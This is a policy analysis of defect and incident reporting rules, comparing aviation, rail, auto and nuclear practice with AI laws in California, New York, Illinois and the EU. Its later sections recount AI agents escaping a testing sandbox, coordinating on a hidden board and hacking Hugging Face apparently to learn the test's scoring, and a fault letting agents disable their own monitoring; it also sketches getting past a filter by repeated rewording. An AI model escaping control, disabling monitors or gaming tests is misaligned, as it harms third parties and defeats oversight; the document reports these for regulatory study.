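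A defect rule depends on that kind of record. If staff avoid the word "defect", a car maker can more easily put off the decision that starts its five-day reporting period. If the regulator later asks when the company knew, the documents may contain only "issues" and "conditions".

US railroads have a similar problem with liability. Under a 1908 law, injured railroad workers can sue their employer, and compensation depends on how much each side was to blame. Ranney and colleagues argue that this discouraged both sides from openly discussing why accidents happened.

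But lawsuits can also uncover defects. An engineer working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. GM's own investigators hadn't understood why newer cars had fewer failures because the part number was the same. Removing liability altogether would therefore lose a useful source of evidence. The FDA lets a company report a problem without admitting that its device caused harm, which seems better because injured people can still sue.

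### What confidentiality, immunity, feedback and independence each add

Confidentiality protects people who report problems from colleagues and managers as well as regulators. But once NASA has removed a reporter's details, nobody can ask that person follow-up questions.

Immunity removes the official penalty. Linda Connell of NASA told General Aviation News (2012) that it was "the big incentive" for pilots. The railroads provide some evidence that immunity can work without confidentiality. Workers who ran through a switch also had to tell a manager to get protection. At Site 2, crews had sometimes tried to repair damaged switches themselves without telling anyone, which occasionally caused the next train to derail. With protection from discipline, they told managers, who could fix the switch at once. At Site 1, recorded incidents in the category that mainly covers run-through switches rose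 from 0.3 to 2.8 a month, which interviewees attributed partly to better tracking under C3RS.

Feedback gives people a reason to make the effort to report. It also spreads the lessons from reports, which the railroads have found difficult. One team in the 2026 pilot corrected outdated terminology at its own terminal and agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but didn't recommend that they make the change. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, had already found that the FRA fell short of leading practice in communicating safety information from C3RS to the industry.

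Independence makes the other promises easier to believe. NASA does not let ASRS analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines. The distrust of the FAA's own programme in 1975 suggests that independence matters, but NASA also redesigned the programme when it took over, so independence may not be the only reason the new version did better. People can distrust an outside body too. Site 1 left C3RS partly because it doubted that NASA's national database would keep the site and its workers anonymous.

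These observations don't show how much each element contributes, because ASRS and C3RS offer all four together. Site 4 had the same basic design as the others, but it had harsher discipline, less help from workers in carrying out fixes, and poor handling of disputes. Any of these could explain why it failed. A better test would vary one element at a time, for example by giving prompt feedback at some terminals but not others.

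### Does immunity protect negligent people?

Critics of immunity can point to Site 4, where some workers seem to have used reports mainly to escape punishment. Pilots could use ASRS the same way. A pilot who knows that air traffic control has seen a violation can file within ten days and avoid a suspension, even if the report contains nothing new.

The FAA waives penalties for people who report to ASRS, but not for deliberate violations or for people with a recent violation on record. Some careless people will still benefit, because carelessness is often inadvertent. But the FAA would never have learned of many of these events without a report, so it often gives up a penalty it would never have imposed. Fixing a dead spot in radio coverage probably does more for safety than suspending one pilot who flew through it.

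That argument is much weaker for a manufacturer that already has a legal duty to report. FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) covers companies that disclose their own apparent violations, but not those that regulations already require to report failures, malfunctions and defects. ASRS does not replace mandatory reports either. A mechanic can therefore get protection for admitting a mistake while the company still has to report the defect.

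## What counts as a safety defect in an AI system?

A duty to report defects works only if a company can recognize a defect. An engineer judging the slow brake valve could start from the figure in the contract. AI developers often have no such figure, and everyone expects their products to make some mistakes.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a valve

A deviation can exist only where there is a written requirement, and nobody can write down the right answer to every question people might ask a chatbot. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes that developers state what a model is for and where its limits are in an expanded "model card", a standard document describing a model's intended uses. It defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside that stated intent and scope. Developers could leave awkward uses out of the scope, which the proposal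 partly addresses by adding common uses they didn't foresee.

Even a precise specification would have to allow for mistakes. A spam filter that lets one junk email through is working normally, and Cattell and colleagues point out that a report about that email is of little use to the vendor. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more useful. Developers also consider some failures unacceptable even if they happen only once, so no single failure rate can separate defects from ordinary errors.

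Models also change after release. GM changed its ignition switch without changing the part number, which confused its own investigators. Users of an AI service usually can't see which version they have either, and they can't reproduce a fault once the provider has fixed it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need more than the model's name to fix a flaw. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes and runs inside other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems Longpre and colleagues surveyed ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

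The same behaviour can also be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A clear explanation of how substations exchange signals could help a maintenance engineer or an attacker. A deployer may know that a person checks every answer before anyone acts on it, but the developer may not.

The definition used in software security leaves out many AI safety defects. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public catalogue of security faults, covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. An AI system can give a dangerously wrong answer without any such damage. Even attacks on models may not fit the definition well. When the security firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's malware detector, the coordination centre CERT published a note about it, but the weakness did not get a CVE entry.

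### Four definitions and some awkward cases

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as something that allows someone to breach an "explicit or implicit" policy, a definition they take from earlier work, including their own 2025 paper on flaw disclosure. Because the policy can be implicit, people can report a danger that the developer never thought to forbid, but the developer can also reply that no such policy exists.

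Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes using a developer's own safety claims to determine what it must report. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk, with evidence for each claim. After release, it would have to report any event that weakens one of those claims. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't meaningfully help a technical person without cyber expertise to intercept communications on critical infrastructure. If it then found someone using the model to learn how to do this at an electricity substation, it would have to report that, even if the attack never happened.

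The US Defense Department could get a broader definition. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. It defines a "covered AI vulnerability" as an exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" that could, among other things, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported a vote in favour of the bill, with 12 Democrats against.

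Sidhu and colleagues compare definitions of an incident instead of offering one of their own, and some of those definitions leave out near misses.

The table applies each wording literally to the same cases.

| Case | A flaw, for Longpre and colleagues? | Reportable under Ortega's proposal? | A vulnerability in the House Armed Services Committee draft? | An incident under the definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compare? |
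|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a weapons filter works badly in one language, but nobody has exploited this. | Yes, if it lets users break a policy on weapons | Yes, if the developer claimed that the filter was robust and a test result counts as an event | Yes, if the department uses the system | No, because nothing has happened yet |
| A released model proves far better at hacking than its developer said. | Unclear, because the model may break no policy | Yes, if the developer claimed that it could not help attackers | Unclear, because a skill is not obviously a weakness | No, unless its use causes or nearly causes harm |
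| A model helps someone plan an attack on a power grid, but the grid's staff stop it. | Yes, the weakness that allowed the help is a flaw | Yes, if it weakens a claim about cyberattacks | Yes, if the weakness is in a system the department uses | Only if the definition includes near misses |
| A model gives a nurse the wrong drug dose, and she notices. | Probably | No, because it does not threaten national security | Only if the department uses the system and the error reflects a wider weakness | Only if the definition includes near misses |

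The hacking case is the hardest to classify because nothing has malfunctioned. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Gillibrand introduced in June, includes among its "covered incidents" a materially increased capability for cyber offence that the Defense Department has not already been told about. One can also treat the safeguards as defective, since the developer chose them for a weaker model. The case is then a safety defect in the sense used here, provided that the harm could be serious.

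The House draft would catch more cases than Ortega's proposal, but it would also bring in more trivial ones. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and notes that the draft does not define the harms it covers. The law firm advises contractors, who would bear some of the cost of reporting, but its criticism is fair because almost any general-purpose model has some weakness that could result in unintended behaviour. To handle the volume, the draft would have an official sort reports by whether they need a department-wide, programme-level or local response. This moves much of the filtering from the company to the government, which avoids the problem of a confident supplier keeping quiet but requires a well-staffed office.

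Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. If a faulty filter lets 100 dangerous requests through in a month, an incident register could have 100 entries, or none if nobody was harmed. A defect register would have one entry, with the 100 requests as evidence of how serious the defect was.

### Testing a claim of 1 in 1,000

The developer in the earlier example, whose filter blocks requests for help with making weapons, might claim in writing that the filter misses at most 1 dangerous request in 1,000. Testers might then send 1,000 such requests and find that the filter catches them all.

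This looks like proof, but a worse filter could easily have done the same. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in 1,000 independent requests is (1 − p)^1000. For a filter that misses 2 in 1,000, twice the permitted rate, this is 0.998^1000, or about 14%. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

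The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%, three times the claimed limit. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 requests without a miss.

They run a second test with 2,000 requests and find 4 misses, or 0.2%. The usual 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.05% to about 0.5%. A filter with the lower rate would produce 4 or more misses in only 2.5% of such tests, and one with the upper rate would produce 4 or fewer in only 2.5%. The claimed limit of 0.1% lies within the interval, so the test neither proves nor refutes the claim.

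These calculations are valid only if the test requests resemble real ones and the claim is read as an average. An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the filter misses 1 in 50 dangerous requests in the less common language, which make up 2% of all dangerous requests, and 1 in 2,000 of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.05%, or about 0.09%. The filter meets its claim, but a dangerous request is 40 times as likely to get through if it is translated into that language.

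### Two engineers and the same four misses

One engineer at the developer sees no reason to report. She calculates that a filter with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 4 or more misses in about 14% of tests this size, so the result could easily be bad luck. She also combines the two tests, which gives 4 misses in 3,000, or 0.13%, with an interval of about 0.04% to 0.34%. The combined result is slightly more likely at a true rate of 0.1% than at 0.2%.

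Her colleague would report it because the company promised "at most" 1 in 1,000 and neither test shows it has kept that promise. The best estimate from the second test is twice the limit. He won't combine the tests because the company updated the filter between them, so the first test's clean result may not apply to the current filter. If people send 100,000 dangerous requests a month, the claim allows 100 misses, but the upper end of his interval would mean about 500.

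Both engineers' arithmetic is correct. They disagree about which side has to prove its case, as Thiokol's engineers and NASA's managers did over the O-rings, and about whether the old test still applies. A larger test might settle the matter. If the filter missed 20 of 10,000 requests, the interval would run from about 0.12% to 0.31%, and the claim would be false by the usual standard. Sending 10,000 requests is far cheaper than firing 10,000 airbag inflators, though the testers still have to write enough realistic and varied requests.

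They should also read the four requests that got through. If these have nothing in common, they may be ordinary errors. If all four split the request across two messages, the testers may have found a method that works nearly every time, and the 0.2% mostly reflects how seldom they tried it.

### When a written claim fails

The simplest trigger for a report would be evidence that a product does not meet a written claim about its safety. That would have covered the GM switch in 2002, when every set of samples fell below specification, and the missing alert on the 737 MAX. A regulator might consider the 737 MAX report a false alarm, since the FAA later rated the problem as low risk, but the FAA also said that airlines should have been told sooner.

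With a failure rate, someone also has to decide how much evidence is enough to show a breach. The table shows how three possible rules would work for a test of 2,000 requests.

| Rule | Misses needed for a report | Chance of a false alarm if the filter misses exactly 1 in 1,000 | Chance of no report if it misses 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report if the observed rate is above the claim | 3 | 32% | 6% |
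| Report only if the whole 95% interval is above the claim | 6 | 2% | 45% |
| Report unless the test proves the claim at 95% confidence | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The engineers' four misses would require a report under the top rule but not the middle one. The bottom rule is useless with a test this small, because even a perfect score leaves an upper bound of 0.15%, so whoever writes the rule must also set the test's size. Ortega does not say what standard of evidence should show that an event "weakens" a claim. Read literally, the word would cover the second test, since 4 misses in 2,000 are about twice as likely at a true rate of 0.2% as at 0.1%.

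This trigger misses any danger that the developer made no claim about. It would also miss the language weakness if the claim covered only the average. It also rewards companies for claiming little, as Ortega acknowledges. He suggests that the government review each national security case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If the model then helped a novice spread malware, the developer would have to report it even if the case did not cover malware. But a broad claim brings back the argument about what "unacceptable" means, which the written claims were supposed to avoid.

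### When there is a credible route to severe harm

A company could instead be required to report a fault whenever someone can describe a credible way it could lead to severe harm, whatever the company had claimed. This would cover the language weakness and the unexpected hacking ability. It resembles the test in nuclear regulation of whether a deviation could create a substantial safety hazard.

It can also show that a claim was too weak in the first place. Suppose each rewording of a request has an independent chance of getting past the filter. Someone would have an even chance of success after about 350 attempts at a miss rate of 0.2%, or about 690 at 0.1%, and a simple program could send that many quickly. A filter that meets its specification may therefore still leave a route to severe harm, unless the developer notices the attempts and closes the account.

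But people can overlook the route, as GM's engineers overlooked the link between lost power and the airbags. Ortega makes a similar criticism of the OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead to". A developer might learn that someone will use its model to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The staff on duty may not know whether serious harm is plausible if none of them understands water systems or cybersecurity.

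False alarms are the greater problem, because an imaginative person can connect almost any fault in a general-purpose model to a disaster. Wiley Rein also warns that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if a broad reporting duty applies to them. One way to limit false alarms would be to require the reporter to write out each step from the fault to the disaster and name the other safeguards that would have to fail. For the filter, this might mean showing that the missed requests produced usable instructions and that account monitoring would not have stopped the user. An engineer could do that in a page or two, and a reviewer could then dispute a particular step instead of a general sense of danger.

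### When experts still disagree

A third approach is to report a fault when qualified people still disagree about whether it is dangerous after seeing and discussing the evidence. The developer could send the regulator both engineers' calculations, the four missed requests and its plans for a larger test, without anyone having to concede that there is a defect.

This trigger would have suited the Challenger launch, where the data were inconclusive but the engineers' opposition was clear. It would have missed the GM switch, because only one engineer knew what he had approved, and the 737 MAX alert, because Boeing's specialists agreed. A company could also avoid reports by showing the evidence to fewer people or pressing them to agree. The trigger is therefore a poor substitute for the other two, but it can catch cases that they leave to one person's judgement.

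If any objection counted as a safety defect, there would be false alarms. Requiring relevant expertise, written reasons and a short period for more testing would remove many of them. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission file few formal dissents, which is mildly reassuring, though fear keeps some people from filing. AI companies might see more dissents because their engineers agree less about what a safe model looks like.

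Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes between people who report flaws and the companies that receive the reports. MITRE, which runs the CVE system, already does something similar by hearing disputes that other bodies in the system can't resolve. An AI panel would need more than the two sides' summaries, because a company can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check. For the weapons filter, the panel would need all 3,000 test requests, the results, and a record of which version of the filter produced them.

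## What must AI developers report to governments today?

The two engineers disagreed about whether their company should report the four requests that the weapons filter missed. If the filter is already in use, no US law in force in December 2026 would require a report. California requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The EU has its own rules and a voluntary code, and nearly all of these US and EU duties begin only when something has gone badly wrong.

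There is no federal equivalent. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reports, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. According to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks AI companies to monitor their models and use outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

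### Three states, one definition

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that also has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" with extra duties. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

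- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

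A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

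One injury is enough to trigger the loss-of-control clause. But under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a very dangerous model's weights until someone got hurt. Only the deception clause covers an event that has harmed nobody.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing her state's bill, the RAISE Act, with text taken almost entirely from California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger terms back in, but the final text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), kept California's definition of an incident. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definition. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three laws together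 as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ more in their deadlines than in what companies must report.

### What Europe adds

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, though the European Commission could not impose fines for breaching it until August 2026.

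Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than the state definition, but it still requires harm.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, is more demanding. It sets deadlines for each kind of incident and covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. It also requires developers to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and to update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for treating the risks as acceptable. This trigger is close to the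 one Ortega proposed, and a badly leaking weapons filter could meet it before anyone had exploited the filter. But the code is voluntary, and the developer judges whether a finding is "material".

The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. In practice, this should also delay incident reports about those systems, because the reporting duty applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

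### Who must hear, and how fast

| Rule | Start | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Discovering a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
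| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
| All three states | As above | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | A serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
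| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
| EU, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Becoming aware of a serious incident | National market surveillance authority | Up to 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure |

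The 2028 start date in Illinois's frontier AI safety law applies only to safety frameworks and audits, though *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, can be read as applying it to every duty. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for incident reports.

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", a word that nuclear suppliers disputed even though their rule defined it. A developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when its lawyers have finished comparing the facts with the definition of an incident. Illinois prevents this by starting the reporting period once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York uses that test too, but also lists the developer's own determination as an alternative, which could let a slow company argue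 that the period starts only when it makes that determination.

The first report can be short. California asks for the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Unlike a nuclear supplier, the developer doesn't have to describe a remedy or say who else uses the product. The developer "may" file an amended report if it later learns more.

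All three states exempt the reports from public records requests and promise anonymised annual summaries instead. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. In California, a large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the limit rises to $3 million for later violations. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York name only large developers.

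### Risks from models used inside the company

A developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, for example to write its own software. SB 53 also covers this period. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York allows a different schedule only if its new office agrees.

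These summaries are the closest thing to defect reports in the state laws, because they can describe a danger before it causes harm. For example, if a company finds that an internal coding model can switch off the software that monitors it, and its risk assessment covers the problem, the state may learn of it within three months.

But the developer decides how to carry out the assessment, and SB 53 doesn't require the summary to list individual faults or the staff who disagreed with its conclusion. The law does require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess risks from internal use. That makes it hard for them to skip assessing these risks, though a weak framework could still lead to a weak assessment.

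SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model, but it doesn't require them to revise the summaries if they find a flaw after release. The law prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that learned its filter was failing might have to stop advertising it as reliable, though it could do so without telling the state why.

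### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards because they were supposed to be in a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. The models' agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

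| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Agents carry out about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs, and spend about two and a half days inside its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publish detailed accounts |

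OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the discovery date, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* gives most of the other dates. By these dates, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause.

METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Investigators at Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to get solutions to the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

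If the break-in had met each rule's definition and the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it under the New York and Illinois rules, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California. Its public announcement came before all of these deadlines. A shorter deadline would not have helped California, because the problem was how its rule defines a reportable incident.

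### Why it fell below California's threshold

California said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording suggests why. Its clauses on model weights and loss of control apply only if someone is injured, and the agents injured nobody. They did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evade their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But the harm was far below the definition's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only customer content the agents opened at Hugging Face was five datasets, and the company reported no impact on other customers' models or data.

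The clause on deception is harder to rule out, because the secret message board makes deception at least plausible. OpenAI could say that its agents broke through a weak barrier without deceiving anyone. It could also cite the exception for tests, but that defence seems weak because the exception covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. Someone would still have to show that the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase is material.

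The answer would probably have been the same under New York and Illinois law, because both use the same definition. The result under EU law is less clear. Opening five datasets doesn't obviously amount to serious harm to property under the Act, though the code specifically mentions cyberattacks. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said the break-in primarily involved an internal research model, but only one of the two models under test was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI could therefore have disputed whether it had to report.

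The state eventually used other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. These allegations are unproven, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean that the agent attacked anyone. Bonta also said that OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

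OpenAI replied that California's suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What SB 53's author and OpenAI wanted changed

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm within 72 hours of learning about it, even if nobody had been injured. An incident could meet that test through a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The break-in would have fitted that wording much better, though OpenAI could still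 have argued about how much the risk had increased.

SB 1047 also required outside audits, which SB 53 dropped. In February, before the break-in, Wiener predicted that the audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September, he and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called the break-in a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that outsiders would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

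OpenAI also wanted a stronger law, and said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That doesn't commit OpenAI to reporting events like the break-in, since a law can expand safeguards without changing the definition of an incident.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks by trusting companies to disclose it and letting government check their claims. A November review of the law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concludes that California must ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Some of the review's contributors have since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic or OpenAI, so they know the subject well but now work for parties with a stake in it.

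### Cruise's missing 20 feet

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required makers and operators of self-driving cars to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order also covers certain driver-assistance systems. This rule is simpler to apply because the company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash or whether the event shows a wider danger. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and narrowed the duty to report some less serious ones.

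On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the one-day deadline, but its report left out the dragging. This was arguably the most important fact for a regulator, because a human driver had caused the first collision but Cruise's software had moved the car afterwards. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging when the company met officials on 3 October, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. Staff had planned to show officials a video without explaining it, but connection problems interfered with playback.

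California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reports. It also admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal with federal prosecutors.

The crash rule avoided the argument over definitions that kept the Hugging Face break-in outside SB 53. Officials learned of crashes quickly and could ask for more information. But a fast report can still mislead if the company filing it chooses what to include. SB 53 is weak here because it requires only a "short and plain statement" and makes corrections optional. A developer could truthfully report that an agent had left its sandbox and leave out what it did next. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover that omission, but a duty to update the report would be easier to enforce.

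Crash reports also don't cover dangerous software that a car company finds in a simulator, since there is no crash to report. The general rules on vehicle defects cover that case, but frontier AI has no similar defect rule.

### What developers can still keep to themselves

A developer that finds a serious defect after releasing a model usually does not have to tell US authorities. One example is the weapons filter that fails in a less common language. Another is a fault that lets agents disable their own monitoring, which Bonta says OpenAI reported finding in October 2026. The monitoring fault alone is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states. If an agent used it to deceive the developer, the clause on deception might apply. Otherwise, the state would learn of the fault only if it appeared in a summary of internal risks or the company chose to disclose it. In Europe, a signatory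 to the code might have to update its model report, but the AI Act's incident duty would apply only if the fault caused serious harm.

These laws also don't cover most near misses. An agent might escape its sandbox, reach a hospital's network and stop because a password fails. No state law would require a report unless the escape involved deception that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Even a successful break-in can fall outside the state definition, as the Hugging Face break-in did. If the figure of more than 80 cases is right, a state currently has to investigate or sue to learn about such events.

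Unlike the FDA's rule for device makers, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to record why it decided an event was not reportable. An official who later asked why the developer hadn't reported the event might find no written explanation.

None of these laws requires a developer to report that its engineers disagree about a danger. The state laws protect some employees who take their concerns to the authorities, but leave the decision to the employee. If the two engineers argue about the weapons filter and their manager decides it is safe, the company can send the state nothing, or a summary of risks that doesn't mention the argument. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, with access to all the material reasonably needed to check compliance. The auditor might find the engineers' disagreement, but only if somebody had written it down.

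## How do defect reports pass between AI developers, suppliers and customers?

An official who learns of a flaw in an AI model can't repair it, and neither can most of the companies that use the model. The report has to reach whoever controls the faulty part, and then everyone else who relies on it. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do little to make this happen, because the reports they require go to officials. Outside the EU, whether one company must warn another depends mostly on their contract. Nuclear purchasers must pass on their reporting duty in every order for a safety part, but AI developers can leave such a term out of their contracts.

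| Route | Who can usually detect the flaw | Who can best judge how serious it is | What requires notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier to developer | The supplier, or the developer if it checks the part | The developer, which knows what depends on the part | Their contract. For high-risk systems, EU law will require a written agreement. |
| Developer to deployer | The developer | The deployer, for its own use | Their contract, plus EU rules on documentation |
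| Deployer to developer | The deployer | The developer, which can check its other customers | Their contract. For high-risk systems, EU law will also require notice to the system's provider. |
| Outside researcher to developer | The researcher | The developer, though the researcher may understand the attack better | Usually nothing |
| Testing contractor to its other customers | The contractor or any customer | Each customer, for its own models | Their contracts |

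### From a supplier or base model down to the deployer

Suppose the developer of the leaky weapons filter licenses its model to a software company, which builds a tutoring product and sells it to schools. The developer has the test results, and the software company knows how many pupils write in the affected language. The schools can stop using the product, but someone has to tell them about the defect first.

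Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as permitted uses and input formats, but does not include known flaws. A regulator could argue that failing in one language is a limitation, but the article sets no deadline for reporting it.

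The Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems are stronger. Article 25 requires the provider of such a system and the suppliers of its AI tools, components and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct it immediately and inform deployers where applicable. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, so it is closer to a defect rule than the incident duties are. The high-risk rules would cover software that grades exams but might not cover a tutoring chatbot.

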